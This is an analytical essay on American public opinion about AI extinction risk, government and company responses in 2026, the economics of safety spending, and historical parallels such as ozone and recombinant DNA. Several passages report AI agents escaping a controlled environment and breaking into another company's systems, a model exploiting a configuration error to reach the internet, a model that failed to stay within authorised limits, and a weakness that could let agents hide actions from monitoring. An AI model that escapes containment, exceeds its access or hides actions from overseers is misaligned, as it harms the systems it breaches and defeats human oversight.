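Timing may explain some of the spread, since three of these polls followed a summer of alarming news about AI. But The Pulse of NH's figure is the most recent and the second lowest, so wording must explain much of the spread. People can more easily agree that something "could potentially threaten" survival than that it "will cause the end" of humanity. YouGov also offered "not sure" as an answer, and 18% chose it. Among those who gave an opinion, 54% were concerned.

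People who say they are "concerned" about extinction from AI may mean that they think it is a real possibility, or only that it would be terrible if it happened. In April 2023, YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) found 46% of 20,810 adults concerned. That same month, Rethink Priorities (2023) instead asked 2,444 adults how much they worried about AI and how likely they thought extinction was. It estimated that 72% worried little or not at all, while 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years and 22% within fifty.

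Slightly fewer people feared that "a technology" would end the human race than feared that AI would. AI is a technology, so everyone with the narrower fear should also have the broader one. The difference is small enough to be chance, but if people were reporting a settled view, the broader question should have drawn more agreement. Naming AI probably makes people think of a particular story.

Even more people express concern when a poll asks whether they agree with a statement. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 US voters, cited by Kestin and Soares, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement the following year.

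The most cautious estimate is that between a quarter and a third of Americans will say extinction from AI is likely or a high risk. Even this may overstate how many people believe it. In an earlier YouGov poll, 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 25% said the same of an alien invasion.

### Did the events of summer 2026 change people's minds?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a controlled environment and broke into another company's systems. In September, a researcher at Anthropic, a rival developer, publicly resigned over the danger of extinction, and leading AI companies called for a slowdown. If people had been waiting for a sign that the danger was real, these events should have made them much more concerned.

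YouGov's question about human extinction from AI gives the longest comparison. Concern was 46% in April 2023 and 43% that November, when YouGov asked 1,989 adults. It was 36% in late 2024, according to a poll of 1,110 adults that used the same wording and was reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. By spring 2026, before any of the summer's incidents, it was back to 45%.

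YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* then compared September 2026 with 2023. Concern had risen from 42% to 61% among liberals but was nearly unchanged among conservatives, at 45% and then 44%. Liberals are roughly a quarter of American adults, so the rise among them alone would raise the national figure by about five points. The comparison can't show how much of the rise came after July, and a fright that affected everyone should have raised concern among conservatives too.

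Answers to other repeated questions changed little. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. A three-point difference between samples of that size could easily be due to chance.

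Different pollsters' figures do not form a reliable trend. A Fox News poll in January found that 59% thought AI was moving too quickly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. In May YouGov (2026) put the share at 71%, and in the autumn Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported 64%. Differences in wording and method are a likelier explanation for the drop after May than the public growing calmer.

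A daily survey shows that opinion of AI began to worsen well before the incidents. In *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026), 11 people a day rated their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" on a scale from −3 to +3. Average support was 0.99 in the first month (April to May 2024) and 0.46 in the last (May 2026). Jones estimates that support rose until about April 2025, then fell by almost a point a year. At that rate, it would reach zero around the end of 2026. The 8,551 respondents came from a website that pays people to take surveys, so the trend is more reliable than the level.

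Jones also found that Republicans became more supportive than Democrats in December 2024, just after their party won the presidency and Congress. He suggests that people may trust a powerful new technology more when their own side is in charge. This would also help explain why fear of extinction rose only among liberals.

### Support for rules and for slowing down

Three quarters of the people in YouGov's spring poll wanted more regulation of AI, and 48% wanted much more. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that eight in ten adults want the US government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

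People agree less about how far to go. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought a slowdown would be good, 13% thought it would be bad, and almost a third weren't sure or didn't answer. In the Politico poll, 48% favored pausing AI development and 31% favored continuing it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% preferred that companies slow down and 30% that they stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few of the 2,051 adults surveyed that same month wanted to stop AI completely. People evidently find a temporary stop with a stated purpose more reasonable than a permanent one.

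Most people in the CBS survey also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. When Reuters/Ipsos made people choose, 73% said developing AI safely was more important and 23% said staying ahead of other countries was. A government could therefore claim public support for either racing or slowing down, though the claim would be stronger for slowing down.

On the policy-demand baseline, individuals ask for a good deal. But few poll questions mentioned any drawback. The Quinnipiac question about safety standards did, but the drawback was slower development, which many people would welcome. The climate referendums suggest that support would shrink if the rules raised people's own bills. Americans are sensitive to such costs when AI itself causes them. In a poll described by RealClearPolling, only 12% supported a data centre (a building full of the computers that run AI) if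 it would raise monthly energy prices by $50.

### How much does the issue weigh with people?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity, but respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. American voters ranked climate change itself 24th out of 25 issues, so ranking below it makes AI a low priority.

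The Argument's poll shows the same thing in the United States. It found that 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Of all voters, 25% thought extinction was likely but didn't put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who did both.

So about 7% of those who expected extinction ranked AI highly (2 ÷ 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 ÷ 73). Given the rounding, these shares could be the same. Thinking that AI will probably kill everyone seems to make almost no difference to whether a voter treats it as a leading issue. Most voters who do must be concerned about something else, perhaps their jobs.

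Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through years of public warnings by experts. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots. In a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and those about extinction had the least in every demographic group. These results predate the incidents of 2026, and news of those incidents may have made the subject feel less remote.

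AI had become an election issue by October 2026, more because of data centres than fear of extinction. iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech report on the ABC News poll of more than 2,500 people, describes AI and data centres as important issues in several close races, including those for governor of Ohio and a Senate seat in Michigan. About two thirds of Americans opposed new data centres. A local campaign against a data centre may slow AI slightly, but people can join it because they are concerned about electricity bills or noise.

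### What people do about it

Fear of AI doesn't seem to keep people from using it. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans had used AI and 23% used it regularly, while 58% had little or no trust in it. In the earlier YouGov poll that asked about alien invasions, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Using AI may make its power more believable, or people who follow the subject may both use it more and hear more warnings.

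A worried person who gives up a chatbot loses something useful and has almost no effect on whether AI causes a catastrophe, so continuing to use one isn't necessarily hypocritical. People can reasonably think that AI is good for them but bad for society as a whole. In the ABC News poll, half of Americans said AI was good for them personally, but only 42% said it was good for society. In YouGov's spring poll, 46% expected negative effects on society and 28% expected them on their own lives. As with emissions, voluntary restraint will be rare even among people who would vote for a rule requiring it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), based on a survey of 5,154 adults that summer, describes this combination of use and wariness in its title.

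The people who build AI can make a bigger sacrifice by quitting, as the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September did. Another of the company's scientists, Evan Hubinger, then said that the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years was above 10%. Those who stay may still mean what they say about the risk, since they may think they can make the technology safer from inside.

Donations to AI safety groups, protest turnout and letters to representatives would be better evidence of voluntary action than chatbot use, because people give money or time to reduce the danger. None of these polls measures them or provides a figure comparable to the zero to €18 a tonne that Germans paid for carbon. Getting one would take an experiment in which people could keep real cash or give it to AI safety research.

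The result would still be harder to interpret than those of the climate experiments. Those experiments gave a price per tonne, but nobody knows how much a $100 gift to safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe. How much people give would depend both on how large they think the danger is and on how much they think the research would help. Someone who keeps the money may care a great deal about the danger but doubt that the research will help. An experimenter would have to ask about both beliefs, or offer several remedies.

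### Why concern about AI is harder to measure than concern about climate change

Many people are still forming their opinions on AI, and Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that long-running, comparable surveys of those opinions are rare. People with unsettled opinions will agree with almost anything that sounds plausible. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. A person can hold both views, but a pollster who asked only one of the questions could report that the public is hopeful or fearful, depending on the question.

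"AI risk" also covers very different dangers. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of people said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they worried more about AI agents doing so on their own. Yudkowsky writes about the second danger. Someone who wants strict rules on AI may be thinking of fraud, and rules against fraud might do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

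It is especially hard to find out how worried isolated individuals would be about AI. Few people have worked out the danger for themselves, and by September 2026, 69% of Americans in the Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. People who avoid the news may still have encountered the idea in films such as *The Terminator*. Asking people how worried they are about human extinction also implies that others think it might happen.

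### Is the worry shallow?

Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues give psychological reasons for this: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own experience. On this view, many of the 45% who tell YouGov they are concerned are reacting to a frightening sentence and will soon forget it.

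If Trippenbach and colleagues are right, their explanation counts in favour of Grace's guess, although they don't discuss it. All three of their reasons also apply to somebody reading alone. An isolated individual who learned the facts about AI would still avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth, and would probably do very little, so even a modest response from society could be larger.

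The reply on Yudkowsky's side is that AI would also rank low among voters' concerns if worried people kept silent. Voters tend to judge which issues are political by what politicians and neighbours talk about. Someone who privately fears extinction but never hears it discussed may not think an election can affect it, and so may name the cost of living instead. People can also believe in a danger without ranking it high. In the earlier YouGov poll, 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but few voters choose a candidate on that basis.

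Some evidence suggests that people are not hiding their fear. Quinnipiac's interviewers speak to people directly, and 73% told these strangers that they were concerned about human survival. But admitting a worry when asked is much easier than raising it at work.

The two explanations predict different things about the autumn of 2026. If people were already worried and were only waiting to see that others were too, the companies' public call for a slowdown should have had little effect on private concern but a large effect on how openly people discussed AI and how highly they ranked it. Private concern changed little on most of the repeated questions, which fits this prediction. The Argument could test the rest of it by asking its "top two issues" question again and checking whether voters who expect extinction have become much more likely than other voters to name AI.

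## Do governments and companies do more about AI risk than individuals would?

Governments and companies do more about AI risk than the typical person does by choice, but less than most people ask for. They may also do less than people's spending on their own safety implies they should, though that depends on how dangerous AI is and whether money can make it safer.

Grace's guess is about a danger that people still dispute, so it matters when governments and companies acted. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The public knew of no comparable case before then, so earlier measures were responses to an uncertain danger and are direct evidence about her guess. Later measures were partly responses to actual harm, which might have prompted isolated individuals to act too.

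### Before the break-ins

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Three American states also have laws on such models, and California's and New York's predate the break-ins. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

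New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has similar rules and adds outside audits, which Tam expects to begin in 2028 (*United States*).

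The state laws mostly require openness. A developer has to publish a safety plan, but the state doesn't decide how safe a model must be. The fines are also small, since a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the New York law covers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report, argues that required openness is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, explains California's approach differently, saying that legislators traded away safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied them.

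The US government had taken smaller steps. In June 2026, the president ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government would examine powerful models before their release. The same month, a House committee approved a bill to write the federal AI testing centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Others moved in the opposite direction. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The EU postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. The postponement took effect two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, but lawmakers had negotiated it beforehand. It does little to affect the risk of losing control of AI, because the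 duties on developers of the most powerful models were already in force.

The early record still favours Grace's view. If society had behaved like the students in the smoke-filled room, it would have passed no laws about a danger that so many informed people doubted. But the laws also cover more familiar harms, such as criminals using AI for cyberattacks, so fear of losing control of AI can't be the only reason they were passed.

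### Money for safety and money for AI

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's opinion article *AI oversight*. The annual budget is a little under £1 per person in Britain. Its American counterpart gets $10 million a year, or about 3 cents per person.

Investors spend far more on building AI. OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026) puts venture capital for American AI firms in 2025 at $194 billion, about three quarters of the total for AI firms worldwide. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts all private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion, about 28,600 times the federal testing centre's annual budget. The federal government's own AI contracts and grants averaged $1.7 billion a year from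 2013 to 2024, or 170 times the centre's budget.

These ratios exaggerate the neglect, because government testing is only one kind of safety work. AI developers also employ safety researchers, though no reliable public total exists for what they spend on this. If they spent the equivalent of 1% of American private investment in AI, that would be $2.9 billion, or about $8.40 per American. But not all of that spending would be a response to AI risk. Companies would do some of this work even if nobody feared a catastrophe, because models that follow instructions sell better.

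### After the break-ins

OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August. In September, one of its research models exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model due for public release in October, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

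Budgets leave out the cost of stopping work, but we can put a rough upper limit on it. Suppose the whole American AI industry had stopped for 11 days and lost all the investment it would normally receive in that time. The loss would have been

$285.9 billion × 11 ÷ 365 ≈ $8.6 billion,

or about $25 per American. One company pausing part of its work gave up far less. Nor did the pause settle whether OpenAI's systems were safe. In October, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, said that they had found several new weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

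The White House chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page accord on "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in outside reviewers. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) lists a fourth safeguard, oversight by the company's board.

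By November, the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The federal testing centre, which might have monitored them, had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

California's government wants to go further. The Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations from 18 November. Under these, the state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development. It could also order a dangerous model to be shut down and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. The recommendations were not yet law.

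Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft AI safety bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would require the largest developers to test their models and submit to regular outside review. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that there was a foreseeable, near-term danger of a disaster that would kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The bill would also loosen some rules by overriding some state laws.

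### Were the break-ins a fire alarm?

Yudkowsky predicted that no event would make it clear to everyone that it was time to act on AI. Grace expected concern to build through small steps, each making the next less embarrassing. The summer of 2026 is a test of these predictions, although five months is a short time to judge them.

The best evidence that the break-ins acted as an alarm comes from the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. In early summer, only 6% of voters had put AI among their top two issues. The two questions are very different, because someone can say that many issues weighed heavily, and the exit poll combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of their electricity bills.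 The gap between the results is therefore weak evidence that people had been worried all along and only now felt free to act on it, even though private fear of extinction had changed little.

Other events look much less like an alarm. Everyone who hears a fire alarm knows what to do, but responses to the break-ins varied. OpenAI stopped and restarted, California's advisers proposed shutdown powers, and the president asked companies to police themselves. Crowell & Moring thought the accord took the White House in the opposite direction from its own June order. People could still explain the incidents away. An agent that gets online through a configuration error may look like a security bug, and Baker Botts noted that the incidents disclosed so far had caused no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion.

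Grace's account fits better. The incidents gave people who were already worried evidence to cite besides their own fears. California's governor cited dozens of them in support of rules that build on the state's existing law. After the break-ins, the governor also signed two bills that had been introduced before them, on independent assessment of AI systems and a register of AI auditors. In Congress, more than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new caucus on AI safety.

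The Anthropic researcher who resigned in September resembles the first person to leave the room in Grace's account. The Associated Press reports that Trump made a series of policy changes after the resignation. This is the kind of sequence Grace describes, although the changes were fairly mild and the resignation may not have caused them.

Her account also fits more outcomes than Yudkowsky's, because it allows concern to fall as well as rise. The evidence would have counted against it only if nothing had happened, or if nearly everyone had changed course at once. In fact, people responded without agreeing on what the incidents meant. That response is evidence against Yudkowsky if he thinks the lack of an alarm leaves society close to paralysis, but his narrower prediction, that each new sign would remain open to dispute, has held up well.

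### Compared with what people do by choice

There is no good figure for how much the average person voluntarily pays to reduce AI risk. The median is almost certainly zero, so even the 3 cents per person spent on the American testing centre is more than the typical American gives.

The mean is less certain, because a few rich donors could easily bring average American giving above 3 cents. For example, New York has launched a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI, backed by $55 million in donations and capital. That is more than five times the federal centre's annual budget, although the money may have to last several years and some of it may not be gifts.

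Isolated individuals would also outspend the federal centre three times over if they read a neutral brief about AI and gave an average of 10 cents each. Grace's "much more" therefore depends on counting society's other efforts, including the companies' safety staff, the state laws and the pauses. With those included, society probably does much more than individuals would voluntarily, though this is an easy test for institutions to pass, as it is with roads and sewers.

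### Compared with what people ask for

American policy on AI falls short of what people tell pollsters they want. Three quarters of Americans want more regulation of AI, and 86% would make companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. As of December 2026, no federal law requires this, and the three state laws mainly require companies to publish plans and report incidents.

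This supports Yudkowsky only if people also underestimate how many others agree with them, and nobody seems to have measured that for AI. Winshell's account of the California law suggests that lobbying explains at least some of the shortfall.

Governments can also ask the public directly. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined public consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia. The American consultation covered models that anyone can download and modify, the Colombian one covered a draft plan for adopting AI ethically, and the Australian one covered responsible AI in general.

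| Country | Time allowed | Submissions | Per million people | From individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 5 weeks | 326 | 1 | 74% |
| Colombia, 2024 | 9 days | 73 | 1.4 | 1% |
| Australia, 2023 | 2 months | 510 | 19 | 36% of those published |

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments really changed its policies in response. Colombia published its final plan six days after the consultation closed and kept the draft's structure and content. An American official said his agency had "listened to concerns" but didn't say what they were. Australia did the most, publishing a reply that matched concerns to planned measures and setting up a temporary group of expert advisers.

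It is hard to tell from this evidence whether governments are less cautious than the public wants. In the American consultation, anonymous contributors strongly favoured openly available AI rather than more caution. They got much of what they wanted, since the agency's report that July recommended monitoring such models without restricting them yet. People who respond to consultations also differ from the general public. In Colombia, for example, more than half of the responses came from academics.

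The low turnout may reflect how the consultations were run rather than a lack of interest in AI. None of the governments advertised its consultation widely, and the American one had 9 main questions and 52 sub-questions. People may also think that commenting is pointless. Aaronson and Moreno cite a survey across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which only 32% thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation.

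Australia's higher turnout may have had a cause besides better publicity. During the consultation, an official inquiry reported on "Robodebt", a government scheme that had unlawfully demanded welfare repayments based on automated calculations. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal may have made people more willing to take part. If so, Australians were responding partly to harm that had already happened, as American politicians did after July 2026.

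### What people's own safety spending implies

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies the personal-safety baseline to AI. (Charles Jones is a Stanford economist, and not the Jones who ran the daily survey of opinion on AI.) American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety policies. That implies that a person would pay

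$10,000,000 × 1% = $100,000

to avoid a 1% chance of death. This is more than a year's GDP per person, which is about $85,000. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, Jones says, it could justify paying 5–10% of income each year, provided the money removed the whole danger.

Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Jones is cautious about the comparison because the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. Individuals also chose to limit some of their activity, so the 4% isn't purely a collective response.

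Few people think money could remove the danger from AI completely, so Jones built a model to allow for that. In it, a typical person who cares only about their own life decides how much income to give up to reduce a danger that arrives once. The best amount satisfies

share of income spent ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01 as a cautious value. He puts the risk at 1% and the value of a person's remaining life at about 180 times what they consume in a year, which gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

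The full model assumes that the risk is 1% if nobody does anything. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount of spending could remove more than half. If the danger is ten years away, the optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year until then.

Since all these values are guesses, Jones ran 10 million simulations varying them, with the risk drawn from between zero and 2%. In 65% of the simulations, the best amount to spend was at least 1% of GDP a year. In 33% it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. The average was 8.1%. These results give no weight to future generations. Including one future generation the same size as the present population raises the main estimate from 15.8% to 29.5%.

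To meet even Jones's lower figure, one per cent of GDP, the United States would have to spend about $290 billion a year on making AI safe, roughly what private investors put into American AI in 2025.

### Are those figures too high?

A cost-benefit check suggests that the model's results are much too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and, according to the model, reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000 per person, about a quarter of its cost.

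The model appears to have a units error, because it includes the effect of ten years of spending on the risk but only one year of lost consumption. If we count the full cost, the first dollar spent under Jones's main assumptions buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is zero. The quick estimate of 1.8% falls to about 0.2%. By a rough recalculation, only about one in six of the simulations would justify spending anything.

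The case for heavy spending is strong again if the risk is higher. With the median machine learning researcher's estimate of 5% and the other assumptions unchanged, optimal spending in the corrected model is about 8% of GDP a year. Over ten years, this would cost about $70,000 per person and reduce the risk by an amount worth about $108,000.

Jones's assumption about effectiveness matters just as much. Take the invented figure of $8.40 per American for companies' safety work. At $10 million per life, spending another $8.40 is worthwhile if it lowers each person's chance of death by at least 1 in 1.2 million. Under Jones's main assumptions, the extra money would lower that chance by only about 1 in 2.9 million. But suppose it reduced a 1% risk by a thousandth of its size, to 0.999%. That reduction of 1 in 100,000 would be worth $100 per person, or 12 times the cost.

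So if extra safety work achieves even that much, society spends less on AI risk than people's own safety choices would justify. But if Jones's main assumptions are right, current spending may already exceed that level.

### Would the money help, and do people believe in the danger?

The economist Joshua Gans argues that the only current way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI progress dramatically, and that society doesn't do this because AI is too valuable. If he is right, the main cost of safety is the income people lose by having less advanced AI, and research budgets matter much less. OpenAI's tests of its defences show that spending can fix some weaknesses in how companies contain today's agents, but it may not help contain a system far more capable than its developers.

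Gans also mentions an estimate of about $750,000 per life, instead of $10 million, which another economist, Judy Chevalier, based on what society spends on preventing asteroid impacts. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk is worth $7,500 per person, or about 0.9% of GDP a year for ten years. Current spending on AI would then look less inadequate. But Chevalier's figure reflects what governments spend on a shared danger, so it is a poor objection to the personal-safety baseline. If both figures are right, people value their lives about 13 times as highly as governments do when they spend on asteroid prevention, which counts against Grace on this baseline.

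Other researchers have reached conclusions similar to Jones's. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify large government spending on preventing catastrophes, even if it gives no weight to future generations. They think governments should rely on such analysis because citizens wouldn't accept the sacrifices that a policy built around the distant future might demand. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, model a benevolent planner choosing for everyone. They find that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce extinction risk, and might prefer not to build the most advanced AI at all if some risk remained.

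Growiec and Prettner's result could reverse if extra wealth kept improving people's lives without limit, because the gains from successful AI might then outweigh the chance of extinction. Even then, the planner would pay a lot to make AI safer. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. But their planner, unlike an ordinary person, knows what is best for everyone, so the model tests whether society does enough, not whether it does less than individuals would.

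The personal-safety baseline also depends on what people believe about the risk. Someone who thinks AI could never kill them has no reason to pay $100,000, however much they value their life. Even people who believe the risk is 1% might pay much less, since participants in Schade and colleagues' insurance experiment hardly responded to changes in a vaguely described risk.

If most people don't believe AI could kill them, the median willingness to pay for AI safety can be zero even when the mean is high. Suppose a quarter of people think AI has a 4% chance of killing them, and everyone else thinks the chance is zero. The average estimate is 1%, so people would pay an average of $100,000 each to remove the danger, if they valued it as Jones assumes. But the median person would pay nothing, and three quarters of voters would have no selfish reason to support a tax for AI safety. A government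 that spent nothing would then be doing as much as the median citizen wanted, but spending far less than citizens would pay on average.

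## Do other slow or uncertain dangers show the same pattern?

Climate change and AI are too few cases to show how societies generally treat slow or uncertain dangers. Ozone depletion, genetic engineering, asteroids, pandemics and nuclear power provide five more. In most of these, institutions did more than ordinary people did by choice. But American shoppers began giving up spray cans before their government banned the gas in them, and the public has often feared nuclear power more than experts have.

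### Spray cans

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss. The chemists called for a boycott and a ban, as Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) recount in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*. In response, the industry questioned the science in newspaper advertisements, and a trade magazine suggested that the chemists were Soviet agents.

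Many Americans changed what they bought anyway. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2008) cites an estimate that they soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. But according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), fluorocarbon emissions from aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, a drop of 41%. If people had halved their use of sprays and some of the remaining cans had contained other gases, emissions should have fallen by more than half. The estimate Sunstein cites is therefore probably too high, at least for the years up to 1977.

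Consumers weren't responsible for the whole 41% either, because manufacturers were also changing their products. SC Johnson stopped using CFCs in June 1975, although an industry executive had urged it to wait for a longer study. Oregon passed its own ban. The federal ban, which covered most sprays, came into force in stages from October 1978.

The public acted first, and the government then went further. The sacrifice was easy because people could switch to a pump spray or a stick deodorant. The news had been full of the warnings, so the shoppers weren't isolated individuals, but they show that people will sometimes act voluntarily on a danger they can't see and that scientists still dispute.

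Governments elsewhere saw the same evidence and mostly did nothing. Resources' *Spray Cans and Ozone Depletion* noted that a few European countries had copied the American ban but most other countries hadn't tried. Fear of looking foolish presumably isn't much weaker in the United States than elsewhere, so it can't explain the difference. Commercial interests may explain some of it. Sunstein says that Britain later opposed strict international limits partly to protect Imperial Chemical Industries, a large domestic producer.

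### The Montreal Protocol

Governments moved ahead of the public on ozone in the 1980s. Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* reports that newspapers in the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union published very few stories about ozone between 1977 and 1985. The science also became less alarming for a time, and a 1982 report by the US National Academy of Sciences suggested that the threat might be smaller than scientists had thought. In 1985, British researchers reported that ozone over Antarctica had been thinning sharply every spring. They blamed CFCs, though they couldn't yet prove it. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required wealthy countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998.

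In a poll a few months later, Americans ranked ozone depletion 14th out of 28 environmental problems, and fewer than half expressed "serious concern". Pielke concludes that governments can act on a danger that isn't a high public priority.

The poll is weaker evidence than it looks, because some people may have worried less once a treaty existed. *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion* lists growing public concern as one cause of the treaty. Many people also kept worrying after the treaty. In 1990, 43% of Americans worried "a great deal" about the ozone layer, compared with 30% about global warming, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans Support Action on Global Warming* (1997). The public probably cared about ozone depletion without treating it as urgent, much as it does with climate change.

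American officials also had a reason to act that didn't depend on anyone being afraid. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, about 170 times as much. Even if no other country had joined, the benefits of the same cuts would have been 65 times the cost. These figures are very uncertain because they count skin cancers prevented as late as 2165, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of 65 before acting alone became a loss. By contrast, most of the benefit of one country's cuts in carbon dioxide emissions goes to other countries.

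The treaty's negotiators also had few companies to deal with. A reader's comment on Pielke's essay quotes a former Dutch environment minister as saying that only 38 companies produced CFCs and "you can put them all in one room". DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had been patenting alternatives and saw a market for them. AI is more like CFCs than carbon dioxide in having few producers, but nobody sells a harmless substitute for advanced AI.

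### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. They planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*. Another scientist, Bob Pollack, objected. Berg discussed the hazards with colleagues and friends, then decided not to go ahead.

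According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), scientists at a 1973 conference discussed the danger informally, then voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into it. The Academy formed a committee under Berg, which in July 1974 called for a voluntary halt to some kinds of experiment. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that the research could resume under safety guidelines. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, then made those guidelines a condition of its grants.

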